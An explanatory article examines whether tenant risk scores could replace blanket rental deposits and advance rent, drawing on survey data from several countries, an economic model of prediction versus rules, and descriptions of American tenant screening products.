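# Tenant Risk Scoring as a Replacement for Blanket Rental Deposits and Rent in Advance

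## How landlords protect themselves against missed rent

Tenant risk scoring uses records about a rental applicant to estimate how likely they are to miss rent. Landlords in the United States already buy these estimates and use them to accept or refuse applicants. Under a further proposal, landlords would use the estimate to set how much a tenant must pay before moving in, so that people with a low predicted risk, including poor people, could get a home with less cash. This would replace blanket rules, such as two months' rent as a deposit or a year's rent in advance, that a landlord applies to every applicant regardless of individual risk.

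Landlords use blanket rules because they usually cannot tell which applicants will pay. Missed rent, or default, is rent that is due but unpaid. In the Federal Reserve's *Housing* (2026), part of a yearly survey of American household finances, 23 percent of renters reported having been behind on rent at some point in 2025, as did 33 percent of renters with family incomes below $25,000. Some of these renters will have caught up within days, so the shares overstate how often a landlord loses money.

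France has good figures on how much landlords lose to missed rent. *Insuring Landlords* (Bézy, Levy and McQuade, 2024) studied tenants covered by Visale, the free public rent guarantee that France started in 2016, and found that the average default came early in the lease and amounted to nearly five months' rent. An eviction case in France takes a year or more, and industry sources put the court costs at €3,000 to €5,000. Most private landlords there are individuals with very few flats, and someone with only one flat to let cannot absorb a bad tenancy the way a company with thousands of tenants can.

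A landlord can try to reduce the chance of missed rent or the loss when it happens. The usual protections are a security deposit, rent in advance, a guarantor and applicant screening. They differ in whether they reduce the chance or the loss, and in who holds the cash in the meantime, which matters a good deal to a tenant with little money.

### Deposits and rent in advance

A security deposit is money that the landlord holds during the tenancy and returns at the end, less unpaid rent and the cost of any damage. It mainly reduces the landlord's loss when a tenant defaults. It may also make default slightly less likely, since a tenant who wants the money back has a reason to keep paying, but this incentive can't prevent default when a tenant has lost a job and has no money. According to *Tenant Insecurity* (Kuehnhoff, Vail and colleagues, 2026), American state laws bar landlords from deducting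 for normal wear and tear and generally require them to itemise what they keep, and some states also require them to put the deposit in an account whose interest belongs to the tenant.

Deposits cover only a small part of a serious default. If a French tenant misses five months' rent, a landlord holding a one-month deposit recovers a fifth of the loss, before court costs. Bézy and colleagues conclude that French deposits mostly insure landlords against minor damage to the home.

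Rent in advance here means more than the usual first month's rent, paid before the period it covers. The tenant cannot miss rent during that period, so a tenant who has paid for two years cannot default until the third. The landlord owns the money from the first day and can spend or invest it, so the tenant has in effect made the landlord an interest-free loan. None of the money is returned at the end of the tenancy.

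Landlords also want rent in advance for reasons that have little to do with default. Onyango (2025), in *Why tenants in Africa pay rent years in advance*, interviewed an engineer and an economist based in Nigeria, who mentioned the risk of default, but also the cost of collecting rent every month, the loans landlords must repay on their buildings, and inflation, which reduces the value of rent paid later. This limits how far risk scoring can replace blanket rules, because a landlord who needs a lump sum to repay a building loan will want it from safe tenants as much as from risky ones.

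### Guarantors and screening

A guarantor is a person or company that promises to pay the rent if the tenant does not. A solvent guarantor can cover far more of the loss than a deposit does, and nobody has to put up cash unless the tenant defaults. Bézy and colleagues report that before Visale, half of France's private landlords required a guarantor, as did close to three quarters of those with student tenants. The guarantor was usually a parent or other relative, who had to show the landlord tax returns and payslips. Another 15 percent of landlords bought insurance against unpaid rent, at 2.5 to 5 percent of the annual rent, but almost all insurers wanted tenants with permanent jobs and a rent below a third of their income. Guarantors are less common in the United States, where 28 percent of people who had moved in the past year had someone co-sign or guarantee the lease, according to *Renters*,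 the property website Zillow's report on its 2025 surveys.

Using a guarantor lets tenants keep their savings, but it relies on their family's finances. Tenants whose parents are poor, dead or abroad may have no one to ask.

Screening applicants before choosing one lowers the chance of missed rent but doesn't reduce the loss if the chosen tenant defaults. It ties up no cash, although applicants often pay for the check; the median recent renter in the Zillow surveys had paid a $50 application fee. French landlords, who have no credit scores to consult, apply rules of thumb, such as a maximum ratio of rent to income, and ask for rent receipts from previous landlords.

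American landlords can buy a tenant screening report from a company, which contains an applicant's credit records, eviction records and often criminal records. A tenant score is a number or recommendation that a company computes from such data to predict how the tenancy will go. *2025 National Renter Survey* (Abdelhadi, Pish and colleagues, 2026) describes screening services as increasingly automated, with algorithms that gather an applicant's records from very large datasets to judge whether the person would make a "good" occupant.

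Many of the eviction records in these files concern people who kept their homes. An eviction filing is a landlord's application to a court to remove a tenant, whatever the outcome. French figures, though from a different legal system, suggest how many cases can end without a police eviction. About 500,000 French households a year receive a formal demand for payment, and some 150,000 cases reach a court hearing. In 2022 the police helped to evict 17,500 households, roughly one for every nine hearings. Other tenants will have left before the police came, but many must have paid or reached an agreement with their landlords.

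### What landlords ask for in different countries

Most renters in the United States pay a deposit, but it is usually fairly modest. In the Zillow surveys, 83 percent of recent renters had paid one, and the median deposit paid was about $800. To secure the home, 73 percent had to pay the first month's rent and 24 percent the last month's. Renters who moved in 2024 or 2025 reported a median rent of $1,300 to the Federal Reserve, so an $800 deposit would cover less than three weeks of missed rent.

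To move in, a tenant needs enough cash to cover the deposit, rent in advance, fees and the first month's rent. The median for this total upfront cost in the United States is about $3,700, according to a Harvard researcher quoted in *More Renters Are Using Tools to Skip Security Deposits* (Carrns, 2026). In New York City, the average was about $13,000 until a recent change in the rules on brokers' fees.

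French law limits the deposit to one month's rent for an unfurnished home and two for a furnished one, which probably helps explain why landlords there rely so heavily on guarantors. The rental payments company PayProp reported in *How a data-led approach can overcome rising upfront tenant application costs* (2026) that the average South African deposit was 1.31 times the monthly rent, or just over R12,000, in the third quarter of 2025. In the Western Cape, the province with the highest rents, the ratio was about 1.69, and a tenant needed more than R31,000 for the deposit and first month's rent. A property manager told Onyango that Kenyan tenants typically pay one month's rent and a one-month deposit, and sometimes three months' rent in total.

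Landlords in Lagos still collect rent for a year or 18 months at a time, in breach of the state's tenancy law, according to *Landlords Ignore Lagos Tenancy Law On Monthly, Quarterly Rents Payment* in the Nigerian newspaper Leadership. In a commentary on a new tenancy bill for the state, ALP describes landlords demanding several years' rent to protect themselves against default.

Advance rent is perhaps most extreme in Ghana, where the legal limit is six months. *Understanding the norms and difficulties with advance rent payments in Ghana* (2024) reports a usual range of 6 to 60 months' rent. Its 362 respondents paid an average of 535 cedis a month and had tenancies of just under two years, which works out to an advance of about 12,400 cedis, or $2,180 at the time. The paper attributes the long advances partly to a housing shortage and partly to a lack of information about tenants, since Ghana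 has no reliable system of references and many tenants work in the informal sector, where income is hard to prove.

### What a low-income household has to save

Differences in local rents and incomes make these rules hard to compare, so this example holds both fixed and varies only the rule. An American household has an income of $2,400 a month, or just under $30,000 a year, the line below which the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies counts renters as lower-income in *America's Rental Housing 2026* (2026). It rents a flat at the recent movers' median of $1,300, which takes 54 percent of its income. That burden is heavy but not unusual, since two thirds of renters below the $30,000 line spend more than half their income on rent and utilities.

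| What the landlord asks for | Cash needed | Months of income |
|---|---|---|
| First month's rent and an $800 deposit, as is typical in the United States | $2,100 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus the last month's rent | $3,400 | 1.4 |
| One year's rent in advance, as in Lagos | $15,600 | 6.5 |
| Two years' rent in advance, as is common in Ghana | $31,200 | 13 |

The same household needs more than seven times as much cash under the Lagos rule as under the typical American one. Real West African figures are similar in size. *Understanding the norms and difficulties with advance rent payments in Ghana* cites an earlier study by Ehwi and colleagues, which found that renters in Dansoman, a district of Accra, had to save a little over seven months' net income for the advance, and first-time renters a little over nine.

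These sums stop people because they have to find the money at once, even though a deposit comes back if all goes well and a tenant who pays a year in advance owes nothing more until the year is over. Using 2022 data, the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies puts the median renter household's cash savings at $1,800, and the median lower-income renter household's at $300. Lower-income renters have $210 a month left after rent and utilities. If the household in the example had $300 saved and put aside the whole $210 each month, leaving nothing for food, it would need almost nine months to reach $2,100 and about six years to reach $15,600.

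Renters who move usually get their old deposit back only after the move, too late to use it for the new one, and they may not get all of it back. *Fannie Mae Research Identifies Challenges Faced by Today's Renters* (Gross, 2024) summarises a 2023 survey of 2,550 American renters for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, in which 19 percent said getting their deposit back was a difficulty in moving out. Their most common complaints were delays and getting less than the full amount.

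### How many renters cannot raise the money

Figures on what tenants paid leave out people who did not move in because of the price. The Ghanaian survey, too, covered only people who had managed to rent a home, and 58.6 percent of them called the advance difficult to pay. The researchers recruited respondents online in 2020, just after a lockdown, so they were far better educated than most Ghanaians and spent more. Poorer tenants presumably find the advance even harder to pay.

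The Fannie Mae survey asked a general sample of renters to compare their problems by how worrying and how frequent they were, and "affording the upfront costs" ranked first. Nearly half named it as a top challenge, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The researchers assumed that rent itself would be the biggest problem and set out to rank the others, so the result does not show that upfront costs are a bigger problem than rent.

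Abdelhadi and colleagues provide better evidence because they also surveyed people who had not moved. In their nationally representative survey, 22.7 percent of adult renters in the United States, or about 17.8 million people, had considered moving or taken steps towards it in the previous two years but had not moved. Of these almost-movers, 39.0 percent, or around seven million adults, said they could not afford the deposit, application fees or move-in fees. Among people who did move, 19.1 percent had faced the same obstacle. Because the question combines deposits with fees, it is unclear how many of the seven million a smaller deposit alone would have helped. Rent was again the bigger barrier, as 70.0 percent of almost-movers could not find a home with a rent they could afford.

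Landlords seldom have to turn anyone away for lack of upfront cash, because most people who see it as an obstacle seem to work out that they can't afford it and don't apply. About one in five people who moved or considered moving had at least one application refused, and roughly two thirds of those applicants learned why. Among people who considered moving but didn't, 31.9 percent of those given a reason cited the deposit or fees. If one in five of all the people who considered moving but didn't were refused, only about 4 percent of them knew they had been refused over upfront cash, while 39 percent named it as an obstacle.

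Screening accounts for more of the refusals. Among the same people who almost moved, 70.6 percent cited a low or missing credit score and 55.4 percent cited an income below the landlord's minimum (people could give several reasons). A lower deposit does not help an applicant whom the landlord has already rejected on those grounds.

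## The argument for replacing one rule with individual predictions

The economic case for scoring tenants instead of charging them all the same deposit draws on a general idea about the value of prediction. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (2022; published in an economics journal in 2024), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model a person who has to act before knowing how things will turn out. Without a prediction, this person does best by taking the same action every time, which the economists call following a rule. A good enough prediction lets the person choose an action case by case, which they call making a decision. They focus on artificial intelligence, which they treat as a way of making better predictions.

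Any rule is sometimes wrong, so people who follow one also spend money on limiting the harm. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish insurance, which is anything that makes a bad outcome less costly, from protection, which makes it less likely. Notre-Dame in Paris let worshippers light candles under an old wooden roof. Its insurance was an alarm, a dry pipe for bringing in water and training exercises for the fire brigade, all of which could only contain a fire that had already started. Fire-resistant materials would have been protection. With a reliable forecast of fire risk, a cathedral could ban candles only on dangerous days and spend less on both insurance and protection.

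The paper's examples are fires, shop stock and farm hedgerows, so applying its model to rental deposits is an extension. The landlord's rule would be to let on the same terms to anyone who passes a few basic checks. A security deposit is mainly insurance, and rent in advance is closer to protection. A landlord with good predictions could ask only risky applicants for either.

### A thousand tenants

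Suppose 1,000 tenants each rent a home for 1,000 a month, in any currency, and 65 of them default. Each default costs the landlord five months' rent.

The figures are based on France's Visale guarantee, where the average default is about that size. Bézy and colleagues found that 6 to 7 percent of the leases it covered had at least one default within three years. Visale tenants are younger and poorer than most French renters, so other groups may default at a different rate. The example also leaves out damage to the home, legal fees (about another month's rent per default in France) and any money the landlord later recovers from the tenant.

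The defaults cost 325,000 in total. If every tenant pays a one-month deposit, tenants tie up 1,000,000 and landlords recover at most 65,000, a ratio of more than 15 to 1.

A perfect predictor would identify the 65 tenants in advance. If landlords took deposits from only those 65, they would still recover 65,000, and the other 935 tenants would keep 935,000 between them. Most of that money would have been returned at the end anyway, so those tenants would mainly gain the use of it in the meantime. That is worth about 47,000 a year at 5 percent interest, or 187,000 a year if they would otherwise have borrowed the money at 20 percent. The benefit is harder to price for a household with $300 in savings, because the deposit may determine whether it can move.

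What landlords would do about the other 65 is less clear. A landlord who takes a one-month deposit from someone certain to miss five months' rent still loses 4,000. Landlords could demand a five-month deposit instead. The 65 would then have to pay 325,000 between them, and tenants as a whole would still have 675,000 more than under the blanket rule. But turning the 65 away would be simpler. The information that lets 935 people move in cheaply also gives landlords a reason to refuse the people who most need a landlord to accept the risk of renting to them.

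### When a prediction is worth using

In the basic model there are two possible situations and two possible actions, one suited to each. The right action pays R and the wrong one pays a smaller amount, r. The rule is right in a share p of cases, so on average it pays pR + (1 − p)r. The prediction is right in a share e of cases, but using it costs λ (the time and effort of dealing with the information), so it pays eR + (1 − e)r − λ. Switching from the rule to the prediction is worthwhile when

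e − p ≥ λ / (R − r).

The prediction must be more accurate than the rule by at least the cost of using the prediction divided by the cost of a mistake.

This test is hard to pass when the bad outcome is rare. A landlord who treats all 1,000 tenants as reliable payers is wrong about roughly 65 of them. A score that correctly identifies 90 percent of payers and 90 percent of defaulters would wrongly flag about 93 payers and miss about 7 defaulters, for a total of 100 mistakes. By the model's condition, the landlord should ignore this score even if it is free.

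That conclusion assumes that all mistakes cost the same, which isn't true in renting. Suppose a landlord loses one month's rent for each applicant turned away, because the flat stands empty. A landlord who accepts everyone and holds no deposits loses 325,000. One who refuses the 152 people whom the score flags loses 152,000 in empty months and about 33,000 on the defaulters it misses, or about 185,000 in total, so the score is well worth using. An accuracy figure alone is therefore little help in judging whether a tenant score is useful, because that depends on what the landlord does with the score and what each kind of mistake costs.

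Landlords who already have good safeguards gain less from predictions. If existing insurance reduces the cost of a mistake by Δ, and existing protection makes the good outcome more likely by x, the condition becomes

(e − p − x)(R − r − Δ) ≥ λ.

Both brackets are smaller than before. In the example, a landlord who holds a one-month deposit loses 4,000 on a default instead of 5,000, so using a score to avoid a default saves less. A Ghanaian landlord who has collected two years' rent in advance has almost no reason to pay for a score.

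Agrawal and colleagues show that someone choosing everything afresh has no reason to pay for protection after switching from a rule to predictions. The need for insurance falls only if the predictions are right more often than the rule was with its protection in place. If they are right less often, the need for insurance rises because there are more mistakes to cover. If this carries over to renting, a landlord who gave up rent in advance for a mediocre score might want larger deposits.

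High stakes are another reason to keep a rule. In a version of the model where some mistakes are worse than others, acting on predictions can expose a person to a worse mistake than following the rule could. The worse that mistake is, the smaller the gain from switching to predictions. Agrawal and colleagues cite a comparison by the economist Timothy Bresnahan. Amazon may lose a sale when it recommends the wrong product, but Facebook may lose users when it wrongly allows an offensive post, which helps explain why Facebook also employs thousands of human moderators.

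A landlord who takes a deposit from every tenant makes only small mistakes, such as holding money from someone who would have paid anyway, but one who waives the deposit because of a risk score will sometimes face a default with no deposit to cover the loss.

The model also assumes that one person bears all the costs, whereas in renting the landlord sets the deposit and the tenant has to find the money. If landlords waive deposits for the 848 tenants who pass the 90 percent score, they give up about 6,500 that they would have recovered from defaulters, and the tenants keep 848,000. The two sides together clearly gain, but the landlords lose a little and get nothing back unless lower deposits bring them more applicants or higher rent. Real scores are also much less accurate than this one, at least on French evidence.

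### The argument in five premises

The proposal to replace blanket rules with predictions can now be put as an argument:

1. Landlords use blanket rules because they cannot predict which applicants will miss rent.
2. Missed rent is predictable enough, from information available before the tenancy starts, to do better than a blanket rule.
3. When landlords can predict better, they ask for less money upfront.
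4. Low-income renters get a share of this gain.
5. Landlords and regulators can keep errors and discrimination within acceptable limits.

Conclusion: replacing blanket rules with predictions would let low-risk tenants, including poor ones, move in with less cash.

The argument depends on all five. If landlords want deposits for other reasons, even the perfect predictor in the example might free very little of the 935,000. If only well-paid people score as low-risk, scoring will mostly help tenants who could have raised the deposit anyway.

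The first premise, about why landlords use blanket rules, is partly true. It has most support in places where landlords know little about applicants.

### Where landlords know little

France has no credit scores, and unpaid rent is landlords' most common worry in surveys by the listings site SeLoger. Bézy and colleagues cite interviews by the sociologists Bonnet and Pollard that suggest small landlords work hard to find tenants who seem safe. This supports the premise, although French landlords' blanket rules mostly concern income and guarantors rather than deposits, which the law keeps low.

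Nigeria is a closer match because landlords there respond to the same lack of information by demanding cash. According to Odulaja's *4 Reasons Why Landlords Prefer Collecting Annual Rents Over Monthly Rents*, some landlords would accept monthly rent but have no good way to check whether an applicant can keep paying it. The country's credit agencies are not yet developed enough to rate renters quickly. If fear of default were the only obstacle, better data should persuade these landlords to give up annual rent.

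Some Nigerian start-ups tried to offer monthly rent without the data to assess tenants. *Why African Proptech needs to build infrastructure first before innovation*, an article on the African technology site Condia, describes companies that paid landlords a year's rent upfront and collected it from tenants in instalments. Most failed or have struggled since. Sokari Gillis-Harry, the founder of a company that verifies tenants, says they were lending money without the means to judge borrowers. That is plausible, though Gillis-Harry has a commercial interest in the explanation. The article also blames inflation and the fall of the naira in 2023, which left many tenants unable to keep up with payments. Checking applicants' bank records a year earlier would not have predicted this.

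### Whether deposits discourage prediction

The argument depends on the premise that landlords take deposits because they can't predict which tenants will cause losses. But holding deposits may also be why landlords don't bother to make such predictions.

Economists have studied this possibility in banking, where collateral (property that a borrower forfeits on default) serves much the same purpose as a deposit. In *Collateral versus Project Screening*, Manove, Padilla and Pagano (2001) describe a model of "lazy banks". Banks can examine borrowers' projects and reject those likely to fail, which spares everyone the cost of failure. But if the law protects lenders strongly enough, competition can lead banks to offer cheap loans against collateral and check projects too little. Manove and colleagues conclude that limits on collateral may correct this and make the credit market more efficient.

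By analogy, a landlord with two years' rent in the bank has little reason to call an applicant's previous landlord. Large advances also prevent the evidence for a score from building up. A tenant who pays two years' rent at once makes no monthly payments, so nobody learns whether they would have paid on time. Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar problem with safety rules. In their example, people keep building brick houses after the wolves have gone, because living in brick houses prevents them from learning whether wolves are still a danger. If landlords are lazy in this sense, a better score will not be enough to get them to use it, and a cap on advance rent might do more.

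Some American evidence fits this account. In *Information Asymmetry, Regulations and Equilibrium Outcomes*, Ambrose and Diop (2018) model landlords who see a rough signal of each applicant's quality, such as a credit score, and can pay to learn more. In the model, landlords reject applicants with weak signals outright, accept those with very strong ones, and spend the most on checking those somewhat above the middle. They also spend more when the law makes it harder to remove a tenant or recover unpaid rent.

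Ambrose and Diop compared payment records across 34 states. Where the law favoured tenants, rents were higher but fewer tenants defaulted, which suggests that landlords with less legal protection chose their tenants more carefully. The researchers could not observe the screening itself, so they inferred it from the lower default rate. In their interpretation, the extra screening also kept some people out of rental housing, so more prediction may not widen access.

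Evidence from banks gives the theory less support. Argentiero (2009) compared Italian provinces, using the number of bank employees per unit of credit as a measure of screening. If collateral replaces screening, provinces with more of one should have less of the other, but the two rose together. Argentiero cites a study by Ono and Uesugi with a similar result. Banks with riskier borrowers may want more of both, in which case the pattern is little evidence of what a bank would do if screening became cheaper. Still, landlords who get better information may not stop requiring deposits.

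The expected length of a tenancy may affect whether a landlord screens a tenant or takes a deposit. In *Collateral versus Informed Screening During Banking Relationships*, Karapetyan and Stacescu also treat screening and collateral as alternatives, and find that banks prefer to screen new borrowers when they expect a longer relationship. A landlord might likewise pay for a thorough check on a family that plans to stay ten years, but just take a deposit from someone staying six months.

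### What else a deposit does

Even a perfect prediction of missed rent would not remove every reason for a deposit. Deposits also cover damage, which a tenant can cause without ever paying late. In the example, the 935 reliable payers include some who will break a door or ruin a carpet. A landlord who waived the deposit for all 935 would have to pursue those tenants for the cost of the damage.

Besides encouraging tenants to keep paying, a deposit gives them a reason to take care of the home. It addresses moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Ambrose and Diop note that landlords generally use screening to choose tenants and lease terms to influence what tenants do after moving in. A score can help with the choice, but a tenant who scores well and pays no deposit has less to lose by leaving the home in a mess. Some of those 935 tenants might be reliable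 partly because their deposit is at stake, in which case a predictor trained on tenants with deposits would underestimate the risk from tenants without them.

Deposits can also sort applicants. *Housing Rental Contracts and Adverse Selection* (Miceli, 1989) models landlords who cannot see how heavily a household will use the home. Heavy users could get better terms by posing as light users, so the landlord has to design contracts that lead each kind of tenant to choose the one meant for them.

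Suppose a landlord offers a flat with a deposit of 1,000, or with no deposit but 20 more in rent each month. Over two years the extra rent comes to 480. Tenants who expect to get their deposit back will prefer to pay it, as long as they have the cash. Tenants who expect to lose all of it save 520 by choosing the higher rent. The landlord learns from the choice what the tenants expect to happen, which isn't in any credit file.

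This only works if tenants have the 1,000. Careful tenants without savings have to take the higher rent, which makes them look like careless ones. *What Do Rental Contracts Reveal About Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Benjamin, Lusht and Shilling, 1998) compared American renters who could put up a large deposit with those who could offer little or nothing. Landlords earned returns from the second group similar to those of lenders who charge high interest to borrowers with doubtful credit. The paper attributes this largely to landlords' uncertainty about how tenants will treat the home. Some of the poorer renters were presumably careful people paying for a risk they did not pose. An accurate prediction would help them, but it would have to cover damage as well as missed rent.

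### Why landlords want advance rent anyway

Rent in advance gives landlords even more benefits that prediction cannot replace. Onyango's interviewees mentioned building loans and collection costs. Odulaja adds that rents in Lagos bring in only about 5 or 6 percent of a property's value each year, so owners want the money early to invest in other properties. Annual payment also means fewer gaps between tenants. Some tenants like it too. In a 2020 survey of 201 young professionals in Lagos, 67 percent preferred to pay by the year, mostly to get the bill out of the way. People who can't raise a year's rent might well have answered differently.

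Landlords can insist on these terms because homes are scarce. Odulaja reports that demands for two or three years' rent became much less common in parts of Lagos as the supply of homes grew, even though credit data had not improved. Condia argues that new technology for checking tenants does nothing about the shortage that gives landlords their bargaining power. Gillis-Harry, who has strong reasons to be optimistic, expects monthly rent to reach only 15 to 25 percent of expensive urban rentals even after ten years. Tenants in these homes mostly have high, stable incomes, so they can bear upfront costs most easily.

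The effect of supply also shows up in the United States. In June 2026, 39.7 percent of rentals on Zillow came with a concession, such as a free month or waived fees, up from 35.2 percent a year earlier (Zillow, 2026). Concessions were most common in the Sun Belt, the southern states where developers have been building for years. Landlords there had more empty flats to fill; they had not become better at predicting missed rent. Most of these concessions probably reduced rent or fees rather than deposits, so they are better evidence about upfront costs in general than about deposits.

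### Where landlords know a lot

Five in six recent renters in the United States paid a deposit, although landlords there can buy more information about applicants than almost anywhere else. This suggests that a lack of information is not the main reason for deposits. American landlords nearly always screen applicants in some way, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials*. In a 2025 survey by a software vendor, summarised in Rental Housing Journal's *Survey*, 88 percent of landlords ran screening reports, 82 percent verified credit scores and 90 percent confirmed income, though a vendor's survey may well reach the landlords most likely to do such checks.

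Deposits are more common in the buildings where landlords are likely to know the most about applicants. In the Zillow surveys, 87 percent of recent renters in buildings with at least 50 flats had paid a deposit, compared with 78 percent in detached houses. Large buildings usually have professional managers, while many smaller landlords rely on interviews or rules of thumb, according to the *Response to Tenant Screening RFI* (2023) by the CDIA, the consumer data industry's trade association. The amounts slightly support the premise that landlords with more information rely less on deposits, since the median deposit among those who paid was $1,000 in the large buildings and $1,200 in the houses. But houses also tend to be bigger and contain more that tenants could damage, which may explain the difference.

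A defender of the premise that ignorance causes blanket rules could reply that landlords can have a lot of data and still be unable to predict missed rent. The CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, said in 2022 that screening reports were full of largely unvalidated information of uncertain predictive value. If the reports are that poor, American landlords may be able to predict little better than French ones, and their use of deposits is not evidence against the premise. But this reply makes the next premise, that missed rent is predictable enough, harder to defend, because anyone who blames bad reports for the survival of deposits needs to show that a good report is possible.

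Other reasons for uniform deposits have little to do with risk. A slim majority of American states cap the deposit, according to Kuehnhoff and colleagues. In those states, landlords who already charge everyone the maximum cannot ask riskier applicants for more, however much they know about them.

A single rule is also easier to run. Agrawal and colleagues show that when one person always does the same thing, coworkers can plan around it without asking, but they lose this advantage once the person starts deciding case by case. A letting agent can advertise "one month's deposit", but not a figure that depends on who applies. Carrns reports that some of the fees companies charge in place of deposits can already vary with a tenant's finances, so people may not learn the exact price until they have applied.

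Still, some American landlords adjust the deposit to the applicant. Fannie Mae advises renters to ask whether the amount is flexible, and Carrns notes that people with strong credit scores may qualify for a smaller deposit.

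## How a tenant score is built and used

To set deposits by risk, a landlord needs an estimate of how likely each applicant is to miss rent. Tenant scores sold in the United States come close to such an estimate, but companies produce them in different ways. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the agency that investigates for the US Congress, describes some screening tools that use machine learning to predict how reliable an applicant will be. In machine learning, software finds patterns in past cases.

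### Predictions, checklists and document checks

Many recommendations come from a checklist rather than a statistical prediction. A landlord gives the screening company requirements, such as an income of three times the rent, a minimum credit score and no recent eviction case, and software checks each applicant against them. According to the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), some companies also offer scores in which the landlord chooses how much each item counts. Such a score reflects the landlord's opinions about tenants, which may not match how past tenancies went.

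The result of a checklist can look the same on a screen as a prediction. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) reports a survey of 400 landlords in California. Almost two thirds had received a score or recommendation that TechEquity classed as AI-generated, but only 20 percent reported receiving predictive information, such as the risk of late rent or property damage.

A checklist can turn away people whom a model would rate as safe. TransUnion's *Rental Applications Are Down*, advice to property managers from one of the three national credit agencies, describes an applicant who earns 2.5 times the rent and avoids unmanageable debt. This person fails the usual three-times rule but may be less likely to face eviction than a better-paid applicant with two recent missed payments. Yet the same article advises managers to filter out anyone below their income requirement before paying for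 further screening. A manager who did this with a three-times rule would never see the first applicant's score. Scoring will help poor tenants only if landlords also loosen the income rule.

Other software checks whether an applicant's information is true. The CDIA reports that fake payslips have become more common, helped by websites that produce them. A language model can extract the employer, pay and dates from a payslip or bank statement, while other tools look for signs of forgery. RealPage, a property software company, lists fraud detection, identity checks and income verification separately from its score on its *Resident Screening* product page. These checks make a prediction more reliable by removing false inputs, but they can't establish whether a tenant with a genuine payslip will still have the job in six months.

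### From records to a decision

A screening company first has to find the applicant's records. SafeRent Solutions, for example, keeps its own database of housing court cases and past addresses. It waits until a landlord orders a report to obtain credit files from the national agencies and criminal records from courts. Courts often remove some personal details from their records, so software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses to find likely matches. A wrong match can put a stranger's court case in the applicant's file.

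The company turns the file into a prediction using a model built from past leases. It chooses an outcome to predict, such as eviction, and collects old applications for which it knows what happened. It then uses a statistical method to find which facts in the applications tended to go with that outcome and to give each a weight. When someone new applies, the model applies these weights to their file. TransUnion built its ResidentScore from data on 2.7 million renters and more than 1,500 attributes of each. Companies generally keep their methods secret.

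The model's output becomes a number that is easy to compare, such as a ResidentScore, which runs from 350 to 850 and is higher for safer applicants. For an earlier version, TransUnion (2016) reported eviction rates of 12.3 percent for scores of 350 to 449, 5.8 percent for 500 to 549 and 0.3 percent for 650 to 749. Even in the lowest group, about seven in eight tenants were not evicted.

A landlord can choose between five applicants by knowing only how they rank by risk, but setting a deposit requires the probability of eviction and an estimate of the loss. If an eviction costs five months' rent, roughly the average default under France's Visale guarantee, a 12.3 percent risk means an expected loss of about 0.6 months' rent per tenant. At 0.3 percent, the expected loss is about half a day's rent. Both calculations would be wrong if eviction rates had changed since the company measured them,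 even if the score still ranked people correctly.

The landlord, not the screening company, normally sets the cut-off. SafeRent tells applicants that they may be declined at one property and approved at another. SmartMove, TransUnion's screening service for landlords, also says there is no single cut-off. The cut-off depends partly on how many flats are empty. RealPage's *From "Ability to Pay" to "Willingness to Pay"* advertises that landlords can adjust it to balance risk against occupancy. An applicant might therefore fail in a busy summer and pass the following winter with the same score.

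Software then compares the score and any checklist items with the landlord's settings and returns a result. The CDIA describes the possible decisions as approval, approval with conditions and refusal. A condition could be a higher deposit or a guarantor. The proposal to replace blanket deposits would use conditions much more. For instance, a landlord might ask for no deposit for scores above 650, one month's rent for scores between 500 and 650, and two months' rent for scores below 500.

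Landlords may hesitate to vary deposits between tenants because their advisers tell them to treat everyone alike. The CDIA quotes guidance from the legal publisher Nolo, which warns that lowering the deposit for a single mother but not for other tenants risks a discrimination complaint. A written scale that applies to every applicant would avoid such individual exceptions, but it could still burden some groups more than others.

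Screening companies and their critics disagree about who decides whether to accept an applicant. The CDIA says landlords do, and that they regularly override the initial recommendation. Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* argues that the companies design reports and marketing to make landlords rely on their conclusions. Landlords control the cut-off and the final answer, but they usually cannot inspect how the score works, and when they set a cut-off they also accept the company's choice of what to predict.

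### What the records can show

Credit files are the most common starting point for a tenant score, but they mainly show how people repay lenders and seldom show whether they paid rent. Only 1.7 to 2.3 percent of adult renters have rent payments in their credit files, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper's summary of a 2022 CFPB report.

Renters who repay their lenders often pay their rent too, but many do only one of the two. In Experian's *The State of the U.S. Rental Market Report 2026* (2026), 38.3 percent of renters with rent problems showed no sign of trouble with credit cards, car loans or the other debts Experian tracked. Among renters without rent problems, 39 percent had trouble with one of those debts. A landlord who looked only at credit files would misjudge many people in both groups.

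Companies that sell rent data disagree about how tenants rank rent against other expenses. RealPage says some people will pay for their home before their car or even food, so someone with a bad credit file can still be a reliable tenant. Experian says people often give rent a lower priority, so arrears can grow while other payments stay up to date. Renters probably differ, which is a good reason to look at their rent records directly.

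Eviction records relate more directly to what landlords worry about, but they contain little detail. The CDIA says landlords' criteria often treat a filing as severely as a judgment because both can cost a landlord similar amounts. A tenant who paid the arrears and stayed may therefore look as risky as one the court evicted.

Risk scores usually exclude criminal records. Landlords apply separate rules based on the type, severity and age of an offence, mainly to protect other residents. An applicant with an excellent score can still fail these rules, whatever deposit they offer.

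Rent payment histories show whether the person paid previous landlords. RealPage collects these histories, including on-time payments and late fees, from more than 20,000 housing communities. Experian's RentBureau database holds 49 million lease records on 37 million people. Property managers and rent-reporting services supply the data, so these records are likely to miss many tenants of small landlords and people who have been living with relatives.

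Bank transactions can show current income, spending, savings and often rent payments. TechEquity describes Rent Butter, a start-up that combines bank and credit data to estimate an applicant's financial "runway", or how long their money would last. This could help a self-employed person with no payslips. It is also much more intrusive than a credit check, since a bank statement can reveal medical bills, donations and everyday purchases.

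TechEquity found that a firm called Tract advertised searches of applicants' public social media for undisclosed pets or smoking. Another company, Naborly, offered to predict property damage but did not explain what data or analysis it used. A landlord would need such predictions before giving up a deposit altogether.

### Products on sale in 2026

Four well-known American products differ in what they predict, and one supplies data without making a prediction.

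| Product | Main data | Outcome predicted | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransUnion ResidentScore | Credit files | Eviction | On sale |
| RealPage AI Screening | Rental and credit records | Lease default | On sale |
| Experian RentBureau | Rent payment histories | None; supplies data | In use |
| SafeRent Score | Credit files, rental debts, eviction history | Unpaid rent, lease termination and damage | Unclear |

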